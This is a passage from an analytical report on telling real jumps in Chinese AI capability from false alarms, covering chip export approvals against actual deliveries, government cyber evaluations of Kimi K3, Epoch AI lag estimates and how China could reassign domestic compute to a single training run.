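The public got the approval figures even later, two days after Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips. News reports that week could easily have led readers to think 880,000 chips were on their way, when deliveries had just ended.

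Analysts can correct for this by multiplying approvals by the share that past approvals delivered:

expected deliveries = approved chips × past delivery share

There is little history to rely on. Nvidia's H20 sales after the 2025 reopening were 1 to 2.5% of what its finance chief had thought possible, and the H200 share was somewhere between 7 and 15%, excluding AMD. Chinese policy could change the share suddenly. Approvals shouldn't count as an influx until some other record shows movement.

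New models cause false alarms too. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and the next day Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The headline had some basis, since K3 had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on front-end coding in tests by the evaluator Arena. But a week after the release, two government testing bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reported that K3 was well behind the best American models in cyber operations.

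| Test | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable American models |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated attack on a company network, average step reached out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Software flaws exploited to run the attacker's own code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 |

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only a few tests in one field, so it doesn't refute the coding result, but it does make "erased" look premature. K3 was still a real improvement over GLM-5.2, which reached step 11 and was the best earlier open model at these tasks.

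In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that commentators keep announcing that China is catching up, even though evaluations over the past year have kept finding Chinese models behind. She thinks anxiety leads people to use evidence selectively and to treat China's plans and resources as existing capabilities. That seems right about much of the commentary, though a real jump would at first attract the same headlines.

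### Recognising a jump against the usual lag

To tell whether a Chinese model is a jump in capability, an observer needs to know how far Chinese models normally trail American ones. Epoch AI measures this gap for each day by taking the best Chinese model's ECI score and finding how long ago the leading American model last scored the same or lower, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

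Other measurements give different answers, partly because they compare different things.

| Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, 2023 to about the end of 2025 | 7 months on average |
| Epoch AI | open and closed models, from January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | open and closed models in cyber tests, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the frontier, April 2026 | about 8 months |

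An open model is one whose weights anyone can download. Most leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed, so comparisons of open and closed models overlap a great deal with comparisons of Chinese and American ones.

A model can lag the frontier by different amounts on different tests. CAISI put DeepSeek-V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier on a broad set of benchmarks. On short cyber tasks, it matched a closed model released five months earlier, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. On a long simulated attack, it did worse than a model released seven months earlier that was not among the best of its time. The two agencies agree more closely on Zhipu's GLM-5.2. Both found its cyber skills similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months before it.

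AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open models through most of 2025, so the cyber gap has narrowed. That may reflect better methods or distillation as easily as new chips. AISI also warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the unusually large gains that two closed models made in April 2026. More recent evidence from outside cyber is mixed. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence found a gap of 3% on one benchmark in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) warned in late November of a lag of up to nine months. A percentage gap in test scores can't be converted into months, and it tends to shrink as all the leading models approach the maximum score.

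Index points are easier to convert. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so:

months of progress = 12 × points ÷ 14

A Chinese developer that went from seven months behind the frontier to three would have closed the gap by about 4.7 points. A three-month gap would be smaller than any Epoch AI recorded through the end of 2025, so it would be a reasonable threshold for a jump. But Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6 a score of 151.6 with a range of 148.4 to 159.3, which spans about nine months of progress. Some of that uncertainty probably affects all models equally, so comparisons between models are more precise than the range suggests, but one model's score still isn't enough to establish a jump of this size.

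Converting points to months is also imprecise because the frontier advances in steps. Open models in early 2026 were eight points behind on average, which should mean seven months at the usual pace, but Epoch AI measured the gap directly at four months. Observers should use one method throughout so that a change of method isn't mistaken for a change in the gap.

Even evaluators with direct access to the models can need months to interpret a result. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 performed well above its earlier trends in tests, but said in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that it was unclear whether they marked a new, faster trend. With a Chinese model, observers would face the same question and then have to work out whether chips were the cause.

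### When the chips are already in the country

A developer could get 100,000 H100e for one project without an influx. China has roughly 1.8 million H100e within its borders, so Beijing or a group of companies could reassign under 6% of it to the project. This would require no imports or new Nvidia sales, and Epoch AI's import data would not change. Huawei's Horinger campus alone has an estimated 81,000 H100e. In 90 days at 35% utilisation, it could supply about 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although Huawei's chips might not reach that utilisation in a large training run.

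Because the chips would already be running, the model could be ready about 120 days after the decision, as with rented chips. Moving chips from scattered sites into one cluster would take longer and be easier to notice. A single owner with a large site could instead stop other work there.

An influx of new chips should relieve shortages, whereas a reassignment would take compute away from other users. Cloud prices might then rise, chatbots might slow down, and smaller developers might delay their models. The slow growth of Tencent's cloud business in 2025 was a mild example. If several customers of one provider lost capacity in the same month while its data centres kept running at full power, the cause could be a large private training run, but a sudden rise in demand would look much the same from outside.
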